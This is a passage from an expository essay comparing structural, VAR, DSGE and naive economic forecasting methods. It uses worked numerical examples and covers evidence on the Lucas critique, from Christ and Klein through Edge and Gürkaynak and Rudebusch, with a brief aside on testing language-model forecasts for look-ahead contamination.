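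The prior starts from the guess that each series is a random walk with drift, so next month's expected value is this month's plus a constant. In each equation, the variable's own last value has an expected coefficient of 1, and every other past value has an expected coefficient of 0. Each expected coefficient has a margin of uncertainty, which a forecaster can make narrower for older values and for other variables. The estimate is a compromise between the guess and the data, weighted by the precision of each.

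Suppose that least squares gives a coefficient of 0.7 on a variable's own last value, with a standard error of 0.1, and that the prior is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each is weighted by one over the square of its standard error or deviation, so the data get a weight of 100, the prior gets 25, and the weighted average is 0.76. For the coefficient on some other variable, the data might give 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2, against a prior of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The result is 0.02, and the model nearly ignores that variable. If a longer record gave the same estimate with a standard error of 0.02, the result would be 0.26. Enough evidence can therefore outweigh the prior, whereas a structural modeller who leaves a variable out of an equation fixes its coefficient at 0 however much evidence arrives.

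Doan and colleagues point out that having no prior isn't neutral, because it means treating all coefficient values as equally likely. That puts most of the weight on very large values, which produce erratic and even explosive forecasts. They offered their own prior as a convention that other researchers could reproduce, not as a full account of what they believed, and they reported that forecasts made with it were more accurate than those from equations that used each series alone. But they compared settings of the prior by how well each would have forecast from 1951 to 1980, so Christ's warning about models chosen after looking at the data applies here too.

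Liu expected unrestricted reduced forms to forecast best. Sims disagreed, citing theoretical work showing that in models with many coefficients, restrictions can reduce forecast errors even when they are false, as long as they aren't too false. He used this to explain why people who didn't believe the theory behind the large models were still satisfied with the models' forecasts. A structural model's forecasting success is therefore poor evidence for its structure, since the restrictions may have helped only by reducing the number of coefficients.

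A VAR also doesn't require the forecaster to supply exogenous inputs. In the two-equation economy, an error of 10 in investment caused an error of 25 in the income forecast. Suppose she typically misjudges investment by that much, and the structural equation has a typical error of 15 even when she knows investment. If the two errors are unrelated, the typical total error is about 29. A VAR that predicts income from past values of income and investment with a typical error of 27 would forecast better, although the structural equation would look far more accurate in a test that uses actual investment. But the structural equation may forecast better if she can get a more accurate forecast of investment, such as from a survey of firms' plans.

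### When the average moves

In *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry (2008) give a different explanation of why simple methods do well. They assume that every model is wrong in unknown ways and that economies sometimes change abruptly. They distinguish ordinary inaccuracy from forecast failure, in which a model does significantly worse than its past fit would suggest. Omitted variables and imprecise estimates make forecasts less accurate, but they also make the fit worse, so on their own they rarely cause forecast failure. Clements and Hendry say that overfitting rarely causes it either, unless the sample is very small for the number of variables. They argue that the main cause of failure is a location shift, a sudden change in the average level or growth rate around which a series moves.

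Take a series that has averaged 2, and a model in which half of any gap from 2 closes each period:

forecast = 2 + 0.5 × (last value − 2)

The series then jumps to 5 and stays there. The model predicts 2 for the period of the jump and misses by 3. From then on it predicts 3.5 every period and misses by 1.5, because its forecasts still move back toward 2. A no-change forecast misses by 3 once and is exactly right after that. The model does even worse when forecasting further ahead, since it predicts 3.5, 2.75 and 2.375 for the next three periods. Hendry (2005) remarks that after such a shift, forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data.

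The model fails here because its average is fixed, whether or not it contains any economic theory. Clements and Hendry put ordinary regressions, VARs and DSGE models in the same class, because all of them pull forecasts back towards levels or relations estimated from the past. Their argument therefore counts against VARs as much as against structural models. A VAR with a Minnesota prior may suffer less. If the prior raised the coefficient on the last value from 0.5 to 0.9 while the long-run average stayed at 2, the forecast after the jump would be 4.7 and the repeated miss only 0.3.

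Parameter changes that leave a model's averages the same can matter surprisingly little. In one simulation, Clements and Hendry drastically changed all the intercepts and feedback coefficients of a two-variable VAR while keeping the averages fixed, and the series looked almost the same as before. When they moved the averages by just three standard deviations of the shocks, the series changed visibly at once. In the one-variable model, if the constant changes from 1 to 0.2 and the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.9, the average is still 2, so a series already near 2 stays there. If only the constant changes, from 1 to 2.5, the average moves to 5.

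A forecaster can adapt without giving up her model. One method is an intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. Lucas had observed users of the Keynesian models doing much the same. Exponential smoothing, another old method, moves the previous forecast part of the way towards the latest value. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe it as robust and less prone to overfitting than more complex methods. The table shows the forecasts in the example, with smoothing that moves each forecast halfway to the latest value.

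| Period | Actual value | Model | No change | Model plus its latest miss | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 after | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 after | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 |
| 3 after | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 | 4.63 |

The corrected model overshoots once, because it adds the full miss of 3 to a forecast that had already moved partway, and is exactly right after that.

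These methods are less accurate than the model when nothing has changed. Suppose the series returns halfway to 2 each period, apart from a shock with a typical size of 1. The model then typically misses by 1. The no-change forecast leaves out the pull back towards 2 and typically misses by about 1.15. The intercept correction needlessly adds last period's shock to this period's forecast, which raises the typical miss to 1.41. After a lasting jump of 3, the uncorrected model would typically miss by 1.8 and the no-change forecast still by 1.15. In this example, the no-change forecast is better than the uncorrected model after a lasting shift of more than about 1.2.

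The forecaster can't be sure at the time whether a shift has happened. If the value of 5 came from a statistical error and the series is really still at 2, a no-change forecast will miss by 3 next time and the model by only 1.5. The horizon also matters. Clements and Hendry cite a study of Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, that compared the bank's model with a simple forecast that extended the latest change. The model was more accurate over a single run of 12 quarters, but less accurate when the researchers divided the same period into three and started the forecasts afresh each time.

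These methods also don't predict the jump itself. Every forecast in the table misses it by 3, and Clements and Hendry claim only that the methods prevent a run of further errors. Predicting the jump would require knowing its cause, which is the kind of knowledge that structural models are supposed to contain.

Clements and Hendry's example from Britain shows this. In 1984 a change in the law let banks pay interest on checking accounts, and people began to hold much more money in them. A model of the money stock that had been stable for almost a decade left out this interest rate, which had always been zero. From 1985 to 1989 it kept predicting that the inflation-adjusted money stock would fall, during the fastest rise on record, and nearly all of the outcomes lay outside its 95% range. Using the same estimates to forecast from changes instead of levels removed the bias. But they also note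 that whether the original model breaks down depends on whether someone updates its interest rate variable to reflect the new law. An economist who had thought about why people hold money could have made that update, so forecasting from changes was useful mainly to someone who had not thought about it.

### Sims's reply to Lucas

The Lucas critique seems to apply fully to VARs, because their coefficients mix people's decisions with the policies they expect. Sims (1982) wrote in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* that academic macroeconomists by then regarded the conventional use of models for policy as discredited. He accepted Lucas's logic for a choice between permanent policy rules, but denied that policymakers usually face such a choice.

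Christopher Sims's 1980 paper "Macroeconomics and Reality" describes a central bank that everyone knows is trying to keep prices stable. The bank could publish a formula that tied its decisions to all the past data, but the formula would be complicated and would need revising as the bank learned more. It is easier to project prices every quarter under several possible decisions and choose the one that keeps them steadiest. The bank is then carrying out the policy that people already expect, so past relations should still be a fair guide. On this view, most policy changes are of this kind.

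Sims, who called the Lucas critique "a cautionary footnote", also argued that real changes in policy rules are rare and that people are slow to believe in them. The *Editors' Summary* in Brookings Papers on Economic Activity (1982) gives his reasons. Democratic policy comes from bargaining among many people, none of whom can guarantee that a rule will last. Officials may benefit from announcing a rule and later from breaking it, and the public knows this. Even officials who mean what they say tend to change their behaviour gradually, as evidence comes in. Sims therefore expected the relation between policy and the economy to drift, much as it does when technology changes, and he let the coefficients of his own VAR drift too.

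Lucas had also described the coefficients as drifting, so he and Sims disagreed less about the facts than this phrase suggests. In the earlier example of a drifting coefficient, the typical drift is only 0.04 after one year, compared with 0.2 after 25 years. The smaller number matters for the decisions Sims had in mind, which a central bank makes every few weeks, while Lucas was asking about the lasting effects of a policy.

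Sims treated a policy action in the VAR as one more surprise in an equation, which let him judge how unusual a proposed policy was. He worked out the most likely series of surprises that could produce the Reagan administration's forecast for 1982 to 1984. In that series, growth repeatedly exceeded what one would predict from past data, so he concluded that the forecast was too optimistic.

By the same reasoning, a VAR is a poor guide to a policy far outside past experience, and Sims said that the effects of such policies are uncertain. The Federal Reserve was then trying to bring down inflation, which had mostly risen over the previous decade. In the same issue of the Brookings Papers, Robert Gordon and Stephen King, who preferred traditional structural models, estimated the output lost for each point of lasting reduction in inflation, as a percentage of a year's national income. Their preferred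 structural model gave about 6, and the others gave between 4 and 10. The VAR estimates ranged from almost 0 to 34, depending on which variables were included. Sims replied that forecasting with VARs required more sophisticated techniques than Gordon and King had used.

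## Which kind of model has forecast the economy better

Economists have tested structural models against simpler forecasts since at least 1951, when Christ compared his revision of Klein's model with two rules that use no economics. One rule predicts no change, and the other predicts that this year's change will repeat, so if income has risen from 80 to 84, it forecasts 88. Although Christ gave his model the actual 1948 values of the exogenous variables, which a forecaster at the time would have had to guess, each rule came closer than the model for 7 of 13 variables. The model's largest error was for private output. It predicted a fall of $14.8 billion at 1934 prices, but output rose by $3 billion.

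Yet nine of the model's ten estimated equations had passed a separate test of whether each one fit 1948 about as well as it had fit earlier years. The two results are compatible because that test compared an equation's error only with its own past errors, which may have been large. Solving the equations together can also magnify their errors, as it did in the two-equation economy.

Milton Friedman, who commented on the paper, thought the comparison with naive rules mattered more. He treated the rules as a baseline rather than as rival theories, because someone who believed that nothing drives the economy from one year to the next would forecast no change. A model that can't beat that forecast has captured none of the forces that matter over that period.

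Christ had suggested that the model might still be preferable because it could predict the effects of a policy. Friedman replied that the no-change rule can do that too, by predicting that the policy will have no effect. The evidence behind the model's policy predictions came from the same year-to-year changes that it had failed to forecast, so he called trusting them "a pure act of faith". A poor forecaster can still be a good guide to policy. The true supply and demand equations, for example, would give the effect of a tax correctly even if large shocks made their yearly forecasts useless. But nobody had shown that Klein's equations were true, and their forecasts gave no reason to think so.

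Klein rejected the test because he didn't believe Christ's data, which had real output falling by more than 10% from 1946 to 1947 while employment rose by 2.5 million. He pointed out that he had published his own forecasts in advance, including one of $121.6 billion for net national product in 1946, against Christ's figure of $115.2 billion. Klein argued that his forecasts had been satisfactory if Christ's data were right, and that the test showed nothing if the data were wrong. He also solved a smaller set of six equations for 1948 and beat both naive rules on four of six variables, but he added that a test on one year shows almost nothing either way.

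### The large models of the 1960s

Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, ran a much larger test. He re-estimated seven models on the same data from 1949 to 1960, then compared their one-quarter-ahead predictions for the quarters that followed with those of an autoregression, an equation that predicts a series from its own recent past. As Christ had done, he gave the models the actual values of their exogenous variables.

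In Cooper's summary of 33 variables and groups of variables, the autoregression was the most accurate for 18 in the forecast period. The best of the seven models, built by Gary Fromm, came first for seven of the 33, including real national output. The autoregression did especially well on incomes, prices and interest rates. It came first only when it beat every model that predicted the variable, so it would have won more often against any single model. Cooper also tested whether the structural equations had stayed the same between the two periods, and most had not.

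Stephen Goldfeld, who had built one of the seven models, objected that people rarely need a forecast for only one quarter. An autoregression does well one quarter ahead but gets worse further out. For real output between 1955 and 1966, he cited an autoregression that missed by an average of $3.6 billion one quarter ahead and $14.4 billion six quarters ahead. The Commerce Department's model, another of the seven, missed by an average of $2.4 billion and $5.8 billion. Some of that advantage may have come from being given the future values of its inputs, and Goldfeld acknowledged that such tests overrate models whose inputs are hard to forecast.

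A model's score also depended on which variables the researcher treated as inputs. Goldfeld removed the stock-market and currency equations from the Federal Reserve-MIT model and used actual data in their place. This lowered the mean squared error for real output from 12.2 to 9.9 over 1958 to 1968, but raised it from 9.6 to 12.4 over 1963 to 1968.

Goldfeld also complained that Cooper had run the models mechanically. Cooper had converted Goldfeld's equations from real to current dollars and had ignored each model's latest errors. Using those errors could cut the Commerce Department model's error one quarter ahead by about 25%. Klein had made the same complaint about Christ. The complaint is fair if the question is how well economists forecast with structural models. But Lucas attributed the models' good short-term record to their users' repeated adjustments, so a test without those adjustments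 is the better test of the equations themselves.

*The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* (Nelson, 1972) examined a later version of the Federal Reserve-MIT model and found that single-series equations were again more accurate on the whole in quarters after the model's data ended. Several tests by different researchers therefore showed the early structural models doing badly against very simple competitors at short range. The evidence against them is weaker at a year or more, where a structural model did better in Goldfeld's figures.

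Litterman began issuing real-time forecasts from a small Bayesian VAR around 1980, and they became the first long record for a VAR. Litterman (1986) reported in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* that over five years these forecasts were about as accurate on average as those of the best-known commercial services, which combined large structural models with considerable judgement. The VAR forecasts did better on output and unemployment than on inflation. They were also far cheaper to produce, and anyone with the same data could reproduce them.

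Matching the commercial services is impressive for a small statistical model, but it doesn't show that reduced-form models forecast better. Zarnowitz and Braun later compared several kinds of forecast with a long-running survey of professional forecasters. The survey's average forecast was more accurate than Bayesian VARs in most cases, and more accurate than a well-known structural model for most variables and horizons. Equations that predicted each series only from its own past were generally the least accurate. Many of the professionals consulted both structural and reduced-form models, so their accuracy isn't clear evidence for either kind.

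### Exchange rates and inflation

A structural model may forecast badly only because its user guessed the inputs wrong. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff ruled out this explanation for the poor forecasts of three standard exchange rate models. The models explain the exchange rate between two countries' currencies by differences in variables such as money supply, income and interest rates. Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual future values of these variables and forecast the dollar's rate against the German mark, the yen and the pound up to a year ahead. A forecast that the rate would not change was at least as accurate as any of the three models.

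Economists often cite this result as a defeat for structural models, and it is a severe one because even perfect knowledge of the inputs did not help. Meese and Rogoff also tried autoregressions and a VAR, which didn't reliably beat the no-change forecast either. Their finding therefore supports only the no-change forecast, and only for exchange rates. Traders who expected a currency to rise next month would buy it now, so there is some reason to expect that most predictable changes have already happened.

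In 2001, Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found a similar result for American inflation. They compared a no-change forecast of inflation over the coming year with Phillips curve models, which predict inflation from unemployment or other measures of spare capacity. As Edge and Gürkaynak recount, the no-change forecast was more accurate over 1984 to 1999, and it also beat the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff. The Phillips curve models were mostly regressions with little theory behind them, so a no-change forecast had again beaten both reduced-form models and forecasts that drew on more economics.

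### DSGE models in real time

Diebold wrote in *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting* (1997) that structural forecasting had declined along with Keynesian theory and that DSGE models were about to revive it. Ten years later, Smets and Wouters reported that their DSGE model forecast better than VARs. Several central banks then found that their own DSGE models were competitive with the alternatives.

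Edge and Gürkaynak asked how much weight a central bank should give each kind of forecast. They compared forecasts from Smets and Wouters's DSGE model, a Bayesian VAR with the same seven series, and the Greenbook, a detailed forecast that the Federal Reserve's staff prepared for each policy meeting. For every Greenbook from January 1992 to December 2004, they reconstructed the data available on the day and re-estimated both models. Including the monthly forecasts they later added as a check, they estimated the DSGE model more than 300 times, which took about two months. The Greenbook comparison gave them 104 forecasts of each variable at each horizon, two for every quarter.

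The DSGE model had a lower RMSE than the Bayesian VAR and the Greenbook for both growth and inflation, except that the Greenbook was more accurate on inflation at very short horizons. For inflation, the DSGE model's advantage over the VAR was statistically significant at most horizons, but its difference from the Greenbook was small enough to be due to chance.

Then they asked how good the winner was. For each forecaster they fitted the equation

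actual value = α + β × forecast + error

An ideal forecast has an α of 0 and a β of 1, and explains most of the variation in what happened. The DSGE model's forecasts of inflation for the next quarter had a β of 0.09, so when it predicted inflation one point higher than usual, inflation turned out less than a tenth of a point higher on average. The table gives the percentage of the variation that each set of forecasts explained, adjusted for sample size.

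| Forecast | Horizon | DSGE model | Bayesian VAR | Greenbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Current quarter | 13 | 17 | 48 |
| Inflation | Next quarter | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Inflation | Three quarters ahead | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Growth | Current quarter | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| Growth | Next quarter | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Growth | Three quarters ahead | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Only the Greenbook's estimate of inflation in the current quarter explained much, and forecasters can base that estimate partly on monthly figures already published. These percentages are also too high as a measure of the forecasters' actual accuracy, because they are calculated after correcting each forecaster's average bias and habit of predicting changes that were too large, using α and β values that nobody knew at the time.

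All three did much better on the level of interest rates, but rates move slowly, so anyone who starts from the latest value will get the level roughly right. The DSGE model explained 95% of the variation in the level in the current quarter and 48% three quarters ahead. It explained between 10% and 20% of the variation in changes in the rate.

A constant forecast did about as well as any of the three on growth and inflation, and often better. Edge and Gürkaynak set it to each series' average over the forecast period. No one in 1992 knew those averages, so this was a harder benchmark than a real forecaster could have set. Still, the comparison shows that the models added very little information about when growth or inflation would be above or below average.

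The DSGE model usually beat the other naive benchmark, which repeated the latest quarter's value. This need not conflict with Atkeson and Ohanian's result, because their no-change rule averaged the past four quarters, which cancels much of the noise. Suppose inflation is 2% plus unpredictable noise with a typical size of 1 percentage point. A constant forecast of 2% then typically misses by 1 point. Repeating the last quarter's figure adds that quarter's noise to the forecast and raises the typical miss to 1.41 points. Forecasting one quarter's inflation from a four-quarter average would typically miss by 1.12 points, so a model can beat the latest-quarter rule and lose to the four-quarter average in the same data.

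The errors were large enough to matter for policy. Six quarters out, the DSGE model's RMSE for inflation was about 0.9 points at an annual rate, so a forecast of 2% had a 95% range of about 0.2% to 3.8%. Smets and Wouters's population series also had sharp spikes in quarters when the statistical agency revised its count. Edge and Gürkaynak discovered the spikes only after they had finished estimating, and thought the spikes had probably made both models' growth forecasts worse.

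### Policy that removes what could be forecast

Earlier research had found the Greenbook's inflation forecasts excellent as much as two years ahead, but that research covered years when inflation swung widely. From the mid-1980s until the 2008 crisis, a period economists call the Great Moderation, the American economy was unusually calm and inflation mostly moved at random around a steady average. Edge and Gürkaynak attribute this at least partly to monetary policy. If a central bank forecasts inflation above its target, it raises interest rates until the forecast is back on target. When this succeeds, inflation departs from the target only because of events the bank didn't foresee.

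This effect can be strong. Suppose inflation next year depends on a pressure that economists can already see and a surprise that they can't, each with a typical size of 1. If the bank does nothing, an economist who understands the pressure can explain half of the variation in inflation. If the bank offsets 90% of the pressure, its remaining effect has a typical size of 0.1, and the same economist can explain only about 1% of the variation. She understands the pressure as well as before, and could still correctly predict what would happen if the bank stopped responding.

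A correct model of a well-run economy would therefore forecast poorly, and Edge and Gürkaynak suggest that the DSGE model's poor record could even be evidence for it. But they also point out that a model with no economics in it, in which inflation is a constant plus noise, implies the same failure. If no one could predict inflation in those years, the forecasting record can't show whether a model describes the economy well or contains no economics.

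The explanation also fits some of Edge and Gürkaynak's results better than others. Smets and Wouters's model has both sticky wages and sticky prices, so its central bank faces a trade-off between stabilising inflation and stabilising output, and even the best policy leaves inflation partly predictable. The explanation does not account well for growth either. Good policy might remove predictable gaps between actual and potential output, but growth also depends on changes in potential output. Edge and Gürkaynak proposed simulating data from the model under different policy rules to see how predictable each variable ought to be, but left that work for later.

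They concluded that forecasting ability is the wrong standard for judging a DSGE model. That seems right for the Great Moderation. If so, supporters of DSGE models also lose an argument they had been using, because a lower RMSE than a VAR's during those years is equally weak evidence that the model's structure is correct.

### Rankings that reverse

Bayesian VARs were the usual benchmark in these tests. In *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013) examined whether they were a good benchmark. They tested the Smets and Wouters model on real-time data from 1992 to 2007 with corrected population figures, estimating every model on only the latest 20 years of data. They compared it with the seven-variable Bayesian VAR, a VAR with just growth, inflation and the interest rate, an autoregression for each series, a no-change forecast,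 and an average of several simple equations.

No method was best for every variable and horizon. For growth, the autoregression was generally the most accurate one quarter ahead and the DSGE model two years ahead. For inflation, the reverse was true. The no-change forecast did well on inflation two or more quarters ahead and on interest rates up to a year ahead, but badly on growth. Edge and Gürkaynak had found that, over nearly the same years, a no-change forecast of inflation was less accurate than the DSGE model at most horizons. They had estimated the model on all the data since 1965, so the choice of estimation window may be enough to change which method is more accurate.

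The seven-variable Bayesian VAR tended to forecast worse than both the three-variable VAR and the single-series autoregressions, even with a prior to restrain it. Some of the DSGE model's earlier wins were therefore only wins over a reduced-form model with too many coefficients, a problem the Minnesota prior was supposed to fix. But these tests used priors that Smets and Wouters had set, so the result may not hold for a Bayesian VAR with a better prior.

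The rankings also changed over time. The autoregression was clearly better at forecasting growth in the 1990s, but it had lost this advantage by the mid-2000s, when the DSGE model began to lead. On inflation, the DSGE model got steadily worse relative to its competitors. One explanation, from Gürkaynak and colleagues, is that Smets and Wouters chose the features of their model to fit data up to 2004. A researcher who feeds the finished model only the data available in 1995 still benefits from those choices. A fair test can therefore use only data from after the model was complete, and its inflation forecasts were worst in that period. Christ's *Assessing Applied Econometric Results* (1993) also argues that only data from after a model's construction can properly test it, and that such tests show that models only approximate a changing reality.

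Other comparisons are similarly mixed. In 2015 Maik Wolters tested four DSGE models with data matched to the dates of the Greenbook. Although the models shared most of their theory, their forecasts often differed a good deal. The average of the four was more accurate than the individual models and came close to the Greenbook at medium horizons. In 2018 Ray Fair, a long-time builder of traditional structural models, tested whether DSGE forecasts contain information that past values of the data do not. He regressed actual outcomes on a DSGE forecast and a forecast from past values together. For growth, the DSGE forecasts added information and the past-value forecasts added none. The reverse was true for prices.

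Giacomini reviewed the wider literature on whether economic theory helps in forecasting and gave DSGE models little credit. She found more use for modest pieces of theory, such as accounting identities and stable long-run relations between variables. This middle position seems sensible, because a forecaster can require that spending and income add up without accepting a complete account of how households make decisions.

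### The 2008 recession and the 2021 inflation

A constant forecast does well in calm years, so economists hoped to learn more from the upheavals that followed. Edge and Gürkaynak extended their test to early 2010, using the Blue Chip survey of about 50 private forecasters in place of the Greenbook, which the Federal Reserve releases only after five years. A year ahead, the DSGE model, the Bayesian VAR and the survey all failed to predict the recession, and later its depth. The survey's forecasts improved as each quarter approached because its members followed monthly data and the news, while the two models used only data from completed quarters. The models also implied deeply negative interest rates because neither included the floor near zero, which everyone in the survey knew about.

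Smets and Wouters's model had no banks or credit markets, so it could hardly have predicted a financial crisis. Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide examined a version, based on theory developed before the crisis, in which lenders charge more to firms that look riskier. Given data on corporate borrowing costs up to the end of 2008, this version forecast a sharp fall in output and only a mild, lasting fall in inflation, which is roughly what happened. But borrowing costs had already jumped when the forecast began, so it didn't predict the crisis itself. The researchers also made the forecast afterwards, when they knew which mechanism had mattered.

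Del Negro, Schorfheide and Raiden Hasegawa later found that adding credit markets to the model improved its forecasts during financial stress and worsened them in calm periods. The right structure helped when its mechanism was active, which fits Haavelmo's argument about factors that hardly move. A forecaster who wants that benefit must either use a less accurate model for most of the years before financial stress occurs or find a way to tell in time which version to trust.

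The inflation of 2021 and 2022 again surprised nearly everyone. In December 2020 the median projection of the Federal Reserve's policymakers was that prices would rise by 1.8% in 2021, but they rose by almost 6%. A year later the median projection for 2022 was 2.6%, and prices again rose by almost 6%. The policymakers had both kinds of model available and made these projections by judgement. A no-change rule, which forecasts that inflation will be the same as the year before, would have missed 2021 by even more, because inflation in 2020 was a little over 1%. It would have been nearly exact for 2022 but about three points too high for 2023, when inflation fell below 3%. The policymakers' projection for 2023 was close, at 3.1%. Over the three years, both methods had an RMSE of roughly 3 percentage points.

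Clements and Hendry's account of location shifts fits this pattern, but three years can't show which method is better.

Machine-learning methods are the newest reduced-form models. In a 2021 paper, Marcelo Medeiros and three colleagues forecast American consumer prices from 1990 to 2015 using more than a hundred predictors. The most accurate method was a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each split the data differently. It beat both the no-change forecast and an autoregression. Unlike the old naive rules, a random forest is complex and has many parameters, but averaging the trees protects it from overfitting.

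Language models are much harder to test. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis had Google's PaLM model forecast inflation for 2019 to 2023, and in most years its errors were smaller than those of a survey of professional forecasters. They described these forecasts as in-sample, because the model's training data may have included the outcomes. Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu showed in 2025 that language models can recall exact past values of major economic indicators, and that telling a model to ignore events after a given date doesn't solve the problem. A researcher can leave revised data out of a VAR, but a language model's forecasts count as real-time only if they are of events after the end of its training, and there are still few of those.

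### How much a forecast contest can prove

Most of these tests are short, and short tests rarely show which of two reasonable models is better. Suppose one model's RMSE is truly 1.0 and another's is 1.1, and each makes one forecast per quarter. If their errors were unrelated, the difference in average squared error would typically reach statistical significance only after about 450 quarters, or 112 years. Models that forecast the same economy tend to miss in the same direction, so fewer quarters are needed. But even if the correlation between their errors is 0.9, a researcher needs about 90 quarters to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

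Edge and Gürkaynak had 104 forecasts, two for each of 52 quarters, and a single unexpected shock spoils several overlapping forecasts at once. Some differences in accuracy were still large enough to be statistically significant. But in a sample like this, finding no significant difference is only weak evidence that two models are equally good.

Rejecting a model is harder than ranking two of them. A large error might come from a wrong equation or from a large shock, and any model with random shocks allows for some large ones. Researchers can work around the shortage of data by simulating data from a model and then having the same model forecast it, as Daniel McDonald and Cosma Shalizi did with the Smets and Wouters model.

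These limits matter more when the results are close. Meese and Rogoff gave their models the actual future values of the inputs, and the models still forecast no better than a rule that anyone could apply. More data might have shown a small advantage, but it was reasonable to conclude that the models were of little use for forecasting up to a year ahead.

### What the usual claim gets right

The evidence that reduced-form models often forecast better is strongest for comparisons with the structural models that economists built before about 1975. Simple autoregressions matched or beat those models at short range, even when researchers gave the structural models inputs that no forecaster could have known. Naive rules have also been hard to beat for exchange rates, and for inflation in calm periods.

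VARs have not generally forecast better than DSGE models. The Smets and Wouters model usually had smaller errors than a Bayesian VAR using the same data, and at long horizons it forecast growth better than simpler equations did. Its weakness was inflation, which it forecast less accurately after Smets and Wouters had finished building it.

Much of the confusion comes from using the name "reduced-form" for very different methods. A no-change rule estimates nothing, while a seven-variable VAR can have about 200 coefficients. The rule's success is not evidence for the VAR, which in several of these tests did worse than both the rule and the structural model. The number of coefficients and how quickly a forecast adapts to recent data seem to explain the results at least as well as whether the equations describe decisions. On the evidence from 1992 to 2007, someone forecasting growth could reasonably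 have used an autoregression for the next quarter and a DSGE model for two years ahead, and done the reverse for inflation. They would have had to keep checking which model was more accurate, since the ranking changed within those 15 years.

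## Whether structural parameters stay fixed when policy changes

Forecasting contests can't settle whether policymakers need structural models. That depends on whether reduced-form relations shift enough to matter when policy changes, and whether structural parameters stay fixed. Lucas argued that the relations do shift that much, and economists who use DSGE models for policy assume that the parameters stay fixed. The Keynesians Lucas criticized treated his claim as something to test. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, recounts how the Keynesians replied in the 1970s and 1980s with econometric evidence that the problem had little practical importance.

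### The search for shifting relations

In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and recorded what evidence each one gave. They found almost no evidence for the critique, and many studies that contradicted it for particular relations.

Some evidence against the Lucas critique comes from a test of what econometricians call super exogeneity, applied to the demand for money in Britain. The economist looks for dates when a variable that people have to forecast, such as the interest rate, began to behave differently, then checks whether the equation being studied changed at the same dates. If people decide how much money to hold partly by forecasting interest rates, the money equation should shift when interest rates start to follow a new pattern. If it doesn't shift, the critique either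 doesn't apply to that equation or has an effect too small to detect.

A later review, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), combined the published results statistically and found that support for the critique disappeared once it discounted studies with questionable specifications.

But failing to find a shift is evidence against the critique only if the test would have found one if it existed. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked this with simulated data from a real-business-cycle model, an early type of DSGE model in which changes in productivity drive the economy's ups and downs. He found that the critique was quantitatively important in the simulated economy, but the super exogeneity test couldn't detect it in small samples.

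The household from Lucas's consumption example shows how this can happen. Suppose a new policy lowers the persistence of its income from 0.9 to 0.8, so that it spends 0.20 of each dollar of surprise income instead of 0.33. An economist estimates this coefficient before and after the change, with a standard error of 0.1 each time. The coefficient falls by 0.13, but the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.14, so a test at the 5% level will detect the change only about one time in six. With four times as much data, she would still miss it slightly more than half the time, even though the household's response falls by 40%.

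The usual tests also assume that shocks are equally large before and after the policy change. This is doubtful for the United States because of the Great Moderation, and a change in the size of the shocks can hide a change in the coefficients.

### How large a shift to expect

Even a perfect test will find no shift in a model's parameters if policy has barely changed, or if the economy barely responds to the change. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tried to estimate how much past changes in American monetary policy should have shifted the parameters of a VAR or a similar model. Several studies agreed that the Federal Reserve had changed how it set interest rates. In one set of estimates, it raised its rate by about 0.8 points for each point of inflation from 1960 to 1979, and by about 1.5 points from 1987 to 1997. Yet models that predict the economy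 only from past data often seemed stable over the same decades.

Rudebusch simulated economies in which the critique was true by construction. The people in them look ahead, know the central bank's rule and expect it to last. The bank follows one rule for 120 quarters and another for the next 120. Both rules are based on published estimates for the United States, but he raised some of the estimated responses to inflation because a bank that responds less than one for one makes this kind of model unstable. He then fitted equations that predict output and inflation from past values, as a forecaster who ignores expectations would, and tested whether the coefficients differed between the two halves. He did this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules.

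The test wrongly detects a break about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. In the forward-looking economies, where the coefficients had changed, the median detection rate was 6% and the highest was 16%. The highest rate rose to 45% when Rudebusch roughly doubled the response of spending to interest rates, to a value he considered fairly extreme.

Rudebusch also worked out the shifts directly in a simpler model. One coefficient measures how much of this period's output gap, the difference between actual and potential output, carries over to the next. If people are moderately forward-looking, the coefficient falls from 0.92 to 0.88 when the central bank starts responding much more strongly to inflation and output. If they are extremely forward-looking, it falls from 0.65 to 0.37. Rudebusch thought the extreme case implausible, so he concluded that the critique had mattered little in practice.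 He discounted Lindé's contrary result because Lindé used a type of model that matches actual fluctuations poorly and wrote the policy rules in terms of the money supply.

Rudebusch's conclusion seems right for forecasts of a year or two, but some of his own numbers are less reassuring over longer periods. In one of the more forward-looking economies, the coefficients on past inflation sum to 0.90 under the early rule and 0.73 under the later one. If nothing else responds, a one-point shock to inflation adds up to 10 points over all quarters in the first case and only 3.7 in the second. The test detected a break in that inflation equation in only 13% of samples. The difference is smaller once output and interest rates respond too, and Rudebusch judged the resulting paths to be close. But as Lindé argued, the test would usually have missed a change that might matter to a central bank.

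Rudebusch also left out changes in the central bank's inflation target, although he called their effect on the constant terms an obvious case of the critique. This is a large omission because Lucas's example of a government that exploits the trade-off between inflation and output concerned such a change, and Clements and Hendry found that shifts in averages damage forecasts most. Rudebusch also did not recommend backward-looking models for policy rules outside historical experience.

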